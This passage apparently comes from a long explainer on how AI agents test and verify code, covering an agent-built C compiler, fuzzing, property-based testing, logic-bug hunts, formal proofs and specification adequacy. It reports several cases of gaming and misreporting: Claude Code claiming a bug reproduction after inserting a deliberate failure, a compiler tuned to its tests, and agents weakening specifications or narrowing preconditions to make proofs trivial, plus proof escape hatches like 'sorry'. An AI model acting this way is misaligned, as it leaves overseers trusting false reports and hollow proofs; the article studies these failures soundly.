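Carlini solved this with GCC. Comparing the two compilers' machine code would have been useless, because correct compilers can translate the same file differently. But a kernel can contain files from both compilers, so GCC could stand in for the new compiler anywhere:

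1. The test program picks most of the kernel's files at random and compiles them with GCC. The agents' compiler handles the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault isn't in the files that the agents' compiler handled.
3. If the kernel fails, the test program recompiles some of those files with GCC and tries again, which narrows down the suspects.

If one of 64 suspect files causes the failure, halving the group each time finds it in six more builds. Each agent started from a different random selection, so the agents now found different faults. The method assumes that a single file can cause the failure, but some pairs of files failed only when combined, and Carlini needed a further search to find them. The test also still checks only whether the kernel works, so it misses a badly compiled file that does no harm during the test.

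On x86, the compiler calls GCC for Linux's 16-bit startup code because the agents' own version came to over 60 kilobytes, nearly twice what Linux allows. It also lacks a dependable assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Its programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off, which is easy to miss if the check only tests whether they run.

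InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who objected that a person had to keep redesigning the tests and working around the agents' collisions. That description is fair and matches Carlini's own. A person also had to work out how to use GCC to supply the expected answers, which saved writing them by hand.

### What outsiders found in the compiler

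Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and the C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compared the compiler to the early work of a strong team of undergraduates and called it a milestone. But he judged that several design choices served the tests at the expense of more general solutions, and he expected the compiler to do poorly outside its test suite. He thought the public list of reported bugs confirmed this.

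John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two programs that generate random C programs to test compilers. YARPGen in effect interprets each program while generating it, so it can predict what the program should print. Csmith can't predict the output, so its users compile each program with two compilers, or with optimisation on and off, and compare the results.

Somebody had already tested the new compiler with both Csmith and YARPGen. It silently produced incorrect code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Random programs are much harder to compile correctly than ordinary ones, so these failures don't contradict the 99% pass rate, but they show how much a conformance suite can miss.

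To find out how far the compiler was from being correct, Regehr (2026) ran the fuzzer YARPGen until a program failed, then used another tool to shrink that program to a few lines. Regehr gave Codex the shortened program, along with GCC and LLVM for reference, and asked it to fix the fault. Codex also added a test for each fault. Fixing faults one at a time is important because a fuzzer tends to find the same fault again in new forms. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes this problem as worse for closed-source compilers, because outsiders can't fix them.

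After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs ran overnight without a miscompilation. Regehr then switched to Csmith, and about 200,000 of its programs also ran without a miscompilation. If the programs are independent, a clean run of that length puts the failure rate below roughly 1 in 67,000 with 95% confidence, but only for the kind of programs the generator produces.

Most of the faults involved confusing signed with unsigned numbers, or 32-bit with 64-bit ones. In one case, the compiler wrongly assumed that certain unsigned numbers would fit into the signed 32-bit range, and chose a faulty shortcut for dividing them. Regehr says these are the mistakes of somebody who hasn't read the C standard closely, and doesn't recall ever finding one like them in GCC. Codex went badly wrong only once, when the shrunken program contained undefined behaviour and so had no correct result, but Regehr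 noticed and discarded the fix.

These results are better than Lattner's judgement would suggest. Regehr had thought the compiler might be too specialised for its tests to be made general, but 11 small repairs ruled that out for the part of C that the two generators cover. Regehr expects more such faults in the rest of the language. Lattner also criticised the design, and a badly designed compiler can pass random tests and still be hard to extend. Carlini had trouble with new features breaking old ones, which suggests that this compiler was hard to extend.

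Comparing this compiler with GCC and LLVM also calls for caution because it may share their faults. Lattner believes Claude learned from the code of both and translated large parts of it into Rust. A fault copied from GCC would not show up in a comparison with GCC. YARPGen's predicted answers don't have this weakness, because they don't come from another compiler.

### Agents that write property tests

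Most programs have no equivalent of GCC to compare with, so somebody has to state properties the program should have. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent do this for 100 popular Python packages. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, read a module's code and documentation, wrote down properties the code was supposed to have, and tested them with Hypothesis, a property-testing tool for Python. When a test failed, the agent had to consider whether the test was wrong before reporting a bug.

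It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50, taken from the better-scoring 80%. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting, or about $10 per valid bug and $17 per bug worth reporting. These costs exclude the time people spend sorting good reports from bad. A model grader helped with the sorting. Of the 21 reports to which it gave full marks, 18 were valid.

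One report described a function in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values. Rounding errors sometimes made it return negative ones, and the maintainers accepted a fix. Another report said that a function for the date of Easter sometimes broke a seemingly safe rule by returning a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that the function was behaving as intended, because it also supports the older Julian calendar. The two reviewers also had trouble with such cases, and their first verdicts agreed only modestly more than chance would predict (κ = 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement).

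Maaz and colleagues could not tell how many bugs the agent had missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by planting 365 faults in 40 Python libraries. Each fault breaks a documented rule, goes undetected by the library's own tests and rarely shows up on generic random inputs. The agent gets the documentation and the faulty code, and must write property tests that fail because of the fault and pass once it is removed.

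When told to use Hypothesis and test each documented rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most faults (83.4%) and Grok 4.1 Fast found the fewest (42.1%). Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% with those instructions but 39.3% without them, mostly because it stopped after finding one fault. Without the instructions, it found at least one fault in 97% of the problems but every fault in only 12%. *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* found that naming a technique in the prompt seldom helped, but its agents had to write a program, while the agents here only had to write tests. For Opus 4.8, the useful part of the prompt was probably the instruction to cover everything.

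The agents also failed for different reasons with and without the instructions. Without them, the agents wrote ordinary example tests, and in 59% of the failures that Jing and colleagues sampled, the expected answer was wrong. With property tests, the main problem was the input. In 31% of sampled failures, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have exposed the fault, and in another 31% the generator's range was too narrow to include them. An agent testing the customer merge would make the first mistake if it discarded every list with a missing e-mail address because such lists look invalid.

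A developer can print twenty of the generated inputs and check whether they include the awkward cases, without knowing any of the answers. Running a second agent also helps. Sonnet 4.6 with the instructions reliably found 87% of the faults, and adding its runs without the instructions brought the total to 95%.

### Bugs that break no general rule

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should satisfy, such as never corrupting memory, from properties specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A fuzzer can detect many violations of universal properties because they crash the program. Voting twice doesn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer that relies on crashes will miss it.

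Anthropic calls these logic bugs, and in December 2026 it published a comparison of four ways to find them with a model. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, identifies a possible bug and tests for it. In an informal correctness proof, the model argues that the code obeys its rules, but without the machine-checked logic that would establish this for all inputs. In the other two methods, the model works with a tool: one uses a fuzzer, and the other uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values reach a given point in the program.

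*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of Claude Mythos 5 on 21 old bugs from four open-source projects, mostly the database SQLite and an image library. The model had three runs at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The grader ran these inputs on the program before and after the historical fix, and counted the bug as found if any input gave different results in the two versions. This is differential testing with the repaired program as the oracle, so it works only for bugs that somebody has already fixed.

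| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concludes that the simplest methods worked best. Stating the rule made more difference than the choice between the two best methods, which suggests the hard part was often working out what the program was supposed to do. With symbolic execution, the model flagged 13 of the bugs as possible from reading the code, but the tool could confirm only two. Stronger models also inferred more rules on their own. In code reviews where the rules weren't given, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The set is small, and 17 of the bugs come from two projects, so the gap between 11 and 8 means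 little.

Fuzzers still do well where a crash is enough to reveal a bug. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared Google's fuzzer Fuzzilli with BigSleep, its bug-finding system based on a language model, on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. Groß's two estimates of the overlap were 25% and about 60%, so many of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the tools. Groß recommends using both.

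Anthropic's comparison did not penalise wrong guesses, since one successful input in a thousand was enough. False alarms are a bigger problem for a developer who has no repaired version to compare with. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked models to keep fixing programs without any outside check. The models consistently reported bugs in correct programs and broke them at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. In many runs, the model ended up repeatedly adding and removing the same change.

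A developer can avoid much of this by requiring a failing test before accepting any report. The database company Materialize used models to find hundreds of bugs that its tests had missed, and its *Finding Bugs using LLMs* calls the company's existing test frameworks an essential oracle for confirming them. Somebody still had to review the tests, because Claude Code once claimed to have reproduced a bug after inserting a deliberate failure that completely changed the program's execution path. That test's failure did not show that the original program could fail.

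## Proving that code meets a formal specification

Regehr's overnight runs could only put an upper limit on how often the repaired C compiler fails. Longer runs would lower that limit, but never to zero. A formal proof covers every permitted input. It requires a formal specification, which is a requirement written in a logic that a proof tool can process.

### Dividing by repeated subtraction

Take a program that divides one whole number, *a*, by another, *b*, using only subtraction. It subtracts *b* until what remains is smaller than *b*, and counts the subtractions. This is the whole program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool:

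```
method Divide(a: int, b: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires a >= 0 && b > 0
  ensures a == q * b + r && 0 <= r < b
{
  q := 0;
  r := a;
  while r >= b
    invariant a == q * b + r && r >= 0
  {
    r := r - b;
    q := q + 1;
  }
}
```

At the end, *q* is the quotient and *r* the remainder. Three of the lines don't compute anything. They state conditions for the proof:

- The precondition, after `requires`, must be true before the program starts. Here *a* must not be negative and *b* must be positive.
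- The postcondition, after `ensures`, must be true when the program finishes. Here *a* = *qb* + *r*, and *r* is at least 0 and less than *b*.
- The loop invariant must be true before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. Here *a* = *qb* + *r*, and *r* is at least 0.

Dividing 17 by 5 takes three passes:

| Passes completed | *q* | *r* | *qb* + *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 × 5 + 17 = 17 |
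| 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 × 5 + 12 = 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 × 5 + 7 = 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 |

Each pass takes 5 away from *r* and adds one more 5 to the count, so the total stays at 17. A test with 17 and 5 only checks the bottom row. The proof makes the same argument with letters instead of numbers:

1. Before the loop, *q* = 0 and *r* = *a*, so *qb* + *r* = 0 + *a* = *a*. The precondition rules out a negative *a*, so *r* is at least 0.
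2. Suppose the invariant is true when a pass begins. The pass changes *q* to *q* + 1 and *r* to *r* − *b*, and (*q* + 1)*b* + (*r* − *b*) = *qb* + *r* = *a*. A pass only begins if *r* ≥ *b*, so the new *r* is still at least 0.
3. When the loop stops, *r* < *b*. Together with the invariant, that is the postcondition.
4. The loop does stop, because *b* is at least 1. Each pass therefore lowers *r* by at least 1, and *r* never falls below 0.

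The argument assumes only that *a* ≥ 0 and *b* > 0, so it holds for every pair that the precondition permits. Testing all such pairs of signed 32-bit numbers would take about 146 years at a billion tests per second.

Suppose an agent writes `r > b` in the loop condition instead of `r >= b`. The test with 17 and 5 still passes. But for 15 and 5, the loop stops too early, leaving a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 5. The proof fails at step 3 because the loop can now stop with *r* equal to *b*, and Dafny reports this even if nobody thought to test 15 and 5. A property test with small numbers would probably find this mistake too, but it could easily miss a mistake that only appears with rarer inputs.

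The proof covers only inputs that meet the precondition. The loop would run forever if *b* were 0, so Dafny requires a proof that *b* is positive wherever other code calls the program.

The invariant is usually the hard part. The other two conditions follow from the definition of division, but the invariant describes how this program works, and whoever writes the proof has to discover it. It also has to be strong enough for step 3. If it were only *r* ≥ 0, every pass would preserve it, but step 3 would establish nothing about *q*.

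### Automatic provers and proof assistants

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) divides proof tools into two kinds. Dafny and Verus, the tool for Rust programs, are automatic. They turn the annotated program into formulas like those in steps 1 to 4 and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for a proof by itself. In the division example, the programmer supplies the invariant and the solver does the algebra. If the solver gives up, the programmer adds an intermediate statement as a hint and tries again, often without knowing whether the code is wrong or the proof needs more help.

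Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, in which the author builds the proof from commands such as "simplify this expression" or "treat these two cases separately". A small program, the kernel, then checks the complete proof. This takes more work for something as simple as division, but it allows proofs that no solver would find. Users also have to trust less code. A Dafny user relies on the solver and the translation into formulas, both large programs, while a Lean user relies mainly on the kernel.

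### Why nobody has to read the proof

An agent can use either kind of tool much as it uses tests, retrying until the checker accepts the proof. But unlike passing every test, which can still leave the code wrong, the kernel's acceptance means the theorem is true, however the agent found the proof.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to prove an operating-system theorem that an expert had proved in three steps. Both models used some relevant commands, but one cited a lemma, `hoare_seq_ext`, that doesn't exist. The proof assistant Isabelle returned the error "Undefined fact". A tired reviewer could have missed the mistake because the lemma's name is convincing.

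In Barr and colleagues' terms for test oracles, a proof check is sound with respect to the formal specification but not complete, because it rejects correct code if the agent can't find a proof. A failure may mean that the code is faulty, that the theorem is false, or that the agent hasn't yet found the right approach to the proof, so the loop still needs a limit.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, lists what people still have to trust: the checker, the model of how the processor runs a program, and the statements that the proofs establish. Proofs grow with the size of the code, but nobody needs to read them. The checker and the processor model require one-time effort and can be used for many programs, and the statements are much shorter than the proofs.

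The check must also reject unfinished proofs. In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and in Verus, `assume(false)` makes everything after it provable. Bursuc and colleagues took two precautions that an agent's setup also needs. They searched each answer for such tricks before running the proof tool, and they let models fill in only marked gaps so that the models couldn't weaken the specification.

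Kernels can also have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports a bug in Lean's kernel that affected soundness, so the kernel could have accepted a false theorem. One safeguard is to check the proof again with a second kernel that other people wrote, as Anthropic did with its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

That proof has 13 million lines, and checking it took a lot of hardware. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it, but he quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He refused to make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

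### The old price and the new one

Before language models could help, a full proof took too much work for most projects. The standard example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). He et al. estimate that it took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C, or about two lines of C per person per working day. The simplest version of seL4's formal specification is another 3,000 lines.

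Many of seL4's theorems have the same form as the one about division: if *P* is true before the program *C* runs, *Q* is true afterwards. Logicians write this as {*P*} *C* {*Q*}. One example is the theorem that the two models failed to prove, which establishes that swapping the contents of two slots that hold access rights never leaves a pointer to something that no longer exists.

Early models were bad at proving that code meets a formal specification. GPT-4 proved 20% of a set of fairly easy seL4 theorems, nearly 40% of which needed only a one-line proof. On a harder set, a system with specially trained models proved 88 of 1,077 theorems (8.2%). A system built by He and colleagues raised the success rate on that harder set to as much as 77.6%. In their system, a small trained model suggested one proof step at a time and Isabelle ran each step. Other tools discarded any path that led to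 a false statement, and a conventional prover tried to finish whatever remained. Experts who worked with the system spent 79.8% less effort on writing proofs.

However, these theorems came from a finished project, in which people had already broken the argument into about 20,000 true and useful theorems. That was presumably a large part of the original work, so proving 77.6% of the test theorems doesn't save 77.6% of the 20 person-years.

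Bursuc and colleagues tested "vericoding", their term for giving a model only a formal specification and having it write both the program and the proof. One task is to add two binary numbers represented as lists. The precondition is that each list contains only zeros and ones, and the postcondition is that the value of the result equals the sum of the two input values. Models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the error messages after each failure. They solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Automation explains only part of this ranking, because the task sets differed and Verus has a solver, as Dafny does.

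Most of those tasks involved a single function. Even in that study, models were improving quickly. Their success rate on the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production software. Five months later, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries after a few weeks of work.

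### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes that project, in which Claude wrote the proofs. All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, so each came with fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes the fuzzer's random bytes to one part of the library, its entry point.

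Such a test already implies a specification, which is that the program should exit normally whatever the bytes are. Anthropic and Theorem turned this into something Claude could prove:

1. They compiled the fuzz test and its library into one program, *P*, for RISC-V, a family of processors with a comparatively simple set of instructions.
2. They used a mathematical model of what each instruction does and how Linux responds to the program.
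3. They stated as a theorem that *P* exits normally in this model for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
4. Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it against the theorem.

With |*x*| for the length of an input *x*, the theorem has the form

for all *x*: |*x*| < 64 MB ⇒ *P* exits normally on *x*

The expected outcome is the same as in the fuzz test, but the theorem covers every input under the limit, while the fuzzer tries only a sample. There are about 10²⁴ inputs of exactly ten bytes, and a fuzzer that ran a million a second would need 38 billion years to try just those. Nobody had to write a new specification for each of the 123 libraries, which would have been slow.

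The finished proofs cover 239 entry points. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their total length as about 180 million lines, or around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 17 years to read them all.

A no-crash theorem cannot be proved for a program that can crash. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the libexpat library, and any proof for those programs applies only to the repaired code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove, so the 239 entry points are the successes among a larger number of attempts.

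The theorem covers wrong answers only if the fuzz test includes an assertion that catches them, such as one checking that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. For a few programs, Anthropic had Claude prove more. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. On 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter agreed with the standard version of Python 99.95% of the time, and the disagreements were known edge cases.

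The model of the computer is the other main limit. It assumes a program with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built in. Ordinary programs often run several threads and load shared libraries when they start. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem's observation that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the processors in ordinary computers and phones. A compiler turns the same C code into different instructions for each type of processor. A mistake in the C code that the RISC-V proof rules out is probably absent on x86 too, but the proof doesn't establish that.

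Zellic and V12, the firms behind Leip's project, are working on x86 directly. The routine `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, shows the extra difficulty. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions with 4 jumps. On the x86 processor that Leip's team chose, the usual C library uses a highly optimised version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and calls it before the program's main part begins. The team proved that every run of a small program that reaches its main part ends in a specified way. The proof assumes a particular processor model and assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory.

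### A theorem as the definition of done

In mathematics, the formal statement can be the whole definition of done. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing one in the collection, and each can be reversed. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification, each belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

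Mathematicians had settled on the statement of the classification of finite simple groups long before agents formalized its proof, so the agents had a fixed target. Their work was finished when Lean's kernel accepted a proof of that statement. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations, and nobody had to judge the proofs among them one by one.

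Fixing the statement to be proved also left the agents free to change the proof. The published proof had many small errors and 34 problems that were more serious, the largest in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The team proved that theorem in another way. A grader with a rubric based on the published proof might have marked this as a mistake, but the kernel only checked that the argument was valid.

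A large theorem is also easy to divide among agents, because each lemma in its proof can be checked separately. Carlini's 16 agents interfered with one another when the only test left was whether Linux worked. By contrast, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and finished the whole proof in 11 days. A lemma can be true but useless for the final proof, so a person or agent has to plan which ones to attempt.

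The statement to be proved can be long once its definitions are included. Xena estimates that Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which a person would have to read to be sure that the statement expresses the right theorem. That is about one line of definitions for every 7,700 lines of proof.

### Making faster code safe to try

Requiring a proof can also leave the agent free to change its method. The division program is correct but slow. It needs more than 333 million passes to divide a billion by 3, while long division in binary needs about 30. An agent could switch to long division without changing the precondition or the postcondition. It would need a new invariant and a new proof, but code that uses the program would not have to change.

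The lean-zip project applies this idea to zlib. Its central theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte restores it exactly, at every compression level. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, prints the theorem in full. Agents changed the code to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. If a change broke the proof, the agent had to repair the proof or give up the change.

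*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that lean-zip took 4.57 seconds to compress 212 megabytes of test files, while a Rust program took 5.77. De Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica that proofs act as guardrails and let AI try optimisations that engineers would hesitate to make. Engineers often leave slow code alone because a replacement might fail on some input nobody tests. With a proof, an agent can check whether a risky change preserves the data, then run a benchmark to measure whether it helped.

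This argument is sensible, but lean-zip is weak evidence for it. Other compression libraries are still faster, and lean-zip uses more memory than the Rust program. Nobody seems to have made the obvious comparison by having the same agents optimise the same code with only a good set of tests. The theorem would also be true of a compressor that left its input unchanged, so other checks must show that the files get smaller and that ordinary software can read them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the system that runs Lean programs, which the proof doesn't cover.

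Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, its encryption library, may be a better test, because encryption code needs separate, heavily optimised versions for different processors. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into a form that Lean can process. AI helps with the proofs, and experts remain responsible for the important specifications. Slides from Lean (2026) describe proofs that adapt when engineers rewrite the code. They also quote the impression of Son Ho, a member of the SymCrypt team, that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it," but give no figures comparing the two speeds.

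### Choosing what to prove

Proof suits software that has a short, exact specification, stays in use for a long time and can do serious harm if it fails. Compression, encryption, file parsers and the core of an operating system fit that description. Many people use the same few libraries for these jobs, so one proof can protect a lot of users.

Formal verification also suits rewrites, because the old program can serve as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads code in Rocq and generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. The tool then grades the translations and proofs that models write. Nobody has to write a specification for each program, so human work need not grow with the amount of code.

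Other software is harder to verify. The proof tool needs an exact mathematical definition of what each expression in the language means, which some old languages may lack. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, which is still widely used. A proof about a program that depends on an outside payment service has to assume how that service behaves. A requirement that a page be easy to read can't be stated as a theorem to prove.

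One project may also need several tools. Volunteers and companies are verifying Rust's standard library, and the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that no single tool can verify all of it. Bounded model checking, which examines every behaviour up to a fixed size, works well for straightforward code. Data structures with many pointers need tools that use a more elaborate logic. In the first year, people wrote almost everything by hand, including 725 set-ups for one model checker.

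The customer merge has four properties that would be easy to state formally, and an agent could probably prove them for the central routine. But the merge runs only once, and most of its risk lies in the seven decisions and in the code that reads and writes the database, so tests are enough. A payment routine that runs a million times a day is a much better candidate for proof, at least for the rule that money never disappears during a transfer.

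A team can also benefit from formal methods without finishing a proof. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. With a couple of short prompts, he got 16 proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order of events). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that these bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not establish whether the code is correct. In their view, now that proofs are easier to produce, the difficulty lies in writing the specification and choosing the right model of the program.

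## Checking that a formal specification says what was meant

A sorting program should return the numbers it receives in increasing order. Somebody who writes this down formally may think only of the order, and Dafny will then accept the following program as proved:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a proof that succeeds without giving the author what they asked for. The postcondition requires every number in the output *b* to be at least as large as the ones before it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which satisfies the postcondition because it has no numbers to be out of order.

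The specification also has to relate the output to the input, and several plausible ways of doing so aren't enough. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3.

| Requirement added to "in order" | Wrong output it still permits |
|---|---|
| None | the empty list |
| Same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Same values as the input, ignoring repeats | 1, 3 |
| Same length and same values | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each number appears as often as in the input | none |

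The last requirement is that the output be a rearrangement of the input. In Dafny, this is a second postcondition, `multiset(a) == multiset(b)`, and adding it makes the program above fail verification. Only the specification with both postconditions is fully adequate, meaning that it expresses exactly what its author meant.

### Too weak, too strong or impossible

Let *R* be the set of input–output pairs that the author would accept, and *S* the set that the formal specification permits. The specification is adequate if *S* = *R*. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls it sound if *S* ⊆ *R* and complete if *R* ⊆ *S*, as Barr and colleagues do for test oracles. The specification "in order" is complete but not sound, because it permits every pair the author would accept and also some the author would reject.

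Preconditions and postconditions can both be wrong in either direction:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | Sorted output only has to be in order | Some wrong programs can be proved |
| Postcondition too strong | Each number in sorted output must be larger than the last | Correct programs fail on lists with repeats |
| Precondition too narrow | The list to sort has at most one number | A program that returns its input unchanged can be proved |
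| Precondition too broad | A division program must also handle division by 0 | Correct programs cannot be proved |
| Precondition impossible | The list to sort has fewer than zero numbers | Every program can be proved |

An overly strong postcondition can contradict the rest of the specification. For example, a sorting specification might require the output to be a rearrangement of the input and each number to be larger than the last. No program can satisfy both requirements for the input 3, 1, 3. The proof fails, which alerts people to the mistake. A postcondition that is too weak or a precondition that is too narrow makes the proof easier and gives no such warning. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement.

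An impossible precondition can be hard to spot. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^*x* is 5, then 3^(*x*+2) must be 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. In logic a false premise implies anything, so the formal version of the claim is vacuously true. *Bounded Loops* traces the idea of vacuity to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues on model checking, and notes that commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuous passes.

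Agents often write overly narrow preconditions when they find a task difficult. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, had agents specify and prove small programs in a language where some familiar symbols had swapped meanings, so that a minus sign meant addition. In 31 of 124 attempts without extra guidance, the specification left out inputs it should have covered. Some agents restricted the input so that the program's loop never ran, which made the proof trivial.

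Sometimes the postcondition is missing altogether. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Dafny solutions to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, using a prompt from an earlier study. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that the programs were well formed and would finish. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following instructions, but the 99.1% is misleading as a measure of correctness. The team's own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Most of those failures probably come from inadequate specifications, though a failed test alone can't establish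 the cause.

### Why a proof cannot settle it

A proof tool compares one formal statement with another. The user's intention isn't a formal statement, so the tool can't check the specification against it. In the notation above, the formula determines *S*, but only the user knows *R*. The user could write *R* in logic and have a tool prove that it agrees with *S*, but somebody would then have to check whether the new statement matched what the user meant.

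People can still look for cases where *S* and *R* differ, much as they would test a program.

### Trying the specification on right and wrong answers

For a particular input and output, a specification is usually either true or false. A developer can therefore try the sorting specification on the input 3, 1, 3. It should accept the output 1, 3, 3 and reject the output 1, 1, 3.

The wrong answers have to be nearly right to be useful. Wang and colleagues told the model that wrote their negative cases to aim each one at a plausible mistake. If *n* must be between 1 and 8, trying *n* = 9 exposes every precondition that omits the upper limit. For sorting, 1, 1, 3 is a good wrong answer because it has the right length and the right values. The output 5, 2 is a poor one because even the specification that requires only order rejects it.

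Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used this method to measure how well agents write specifications. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, appeared in May 2026 and has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The agent reads a problem in ordinary language and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. The evaluator then tries the specification on four kinds of case. For a program that finds the first position of a number *k* in a sorted list, counting positions from 0, each kind exposes a different fault:

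| Kind of case | Example | Faulty specification it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Requires every number to be larger than the last |
| Invalid input | 3, 2, 3 | Doesn't require the list to be sorted |
| Correct output | −1 for *k* = 24, which isn't in the first list | Accepts only positions where *k* was found |
| Wrong output | 3 for *k* = 20 in the first list | Accepts any position of *k*, not just the first |

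Verus conditions are written for a prover and don't normally run. For each test case, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus can't prove either, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust and runs it. Many of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break one another's programs. An average task has 158 cases that the specification should accept and 76 that it should reject, and the specification has to get all of them right.

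| Model | All cases right | All valid inputs and correct outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

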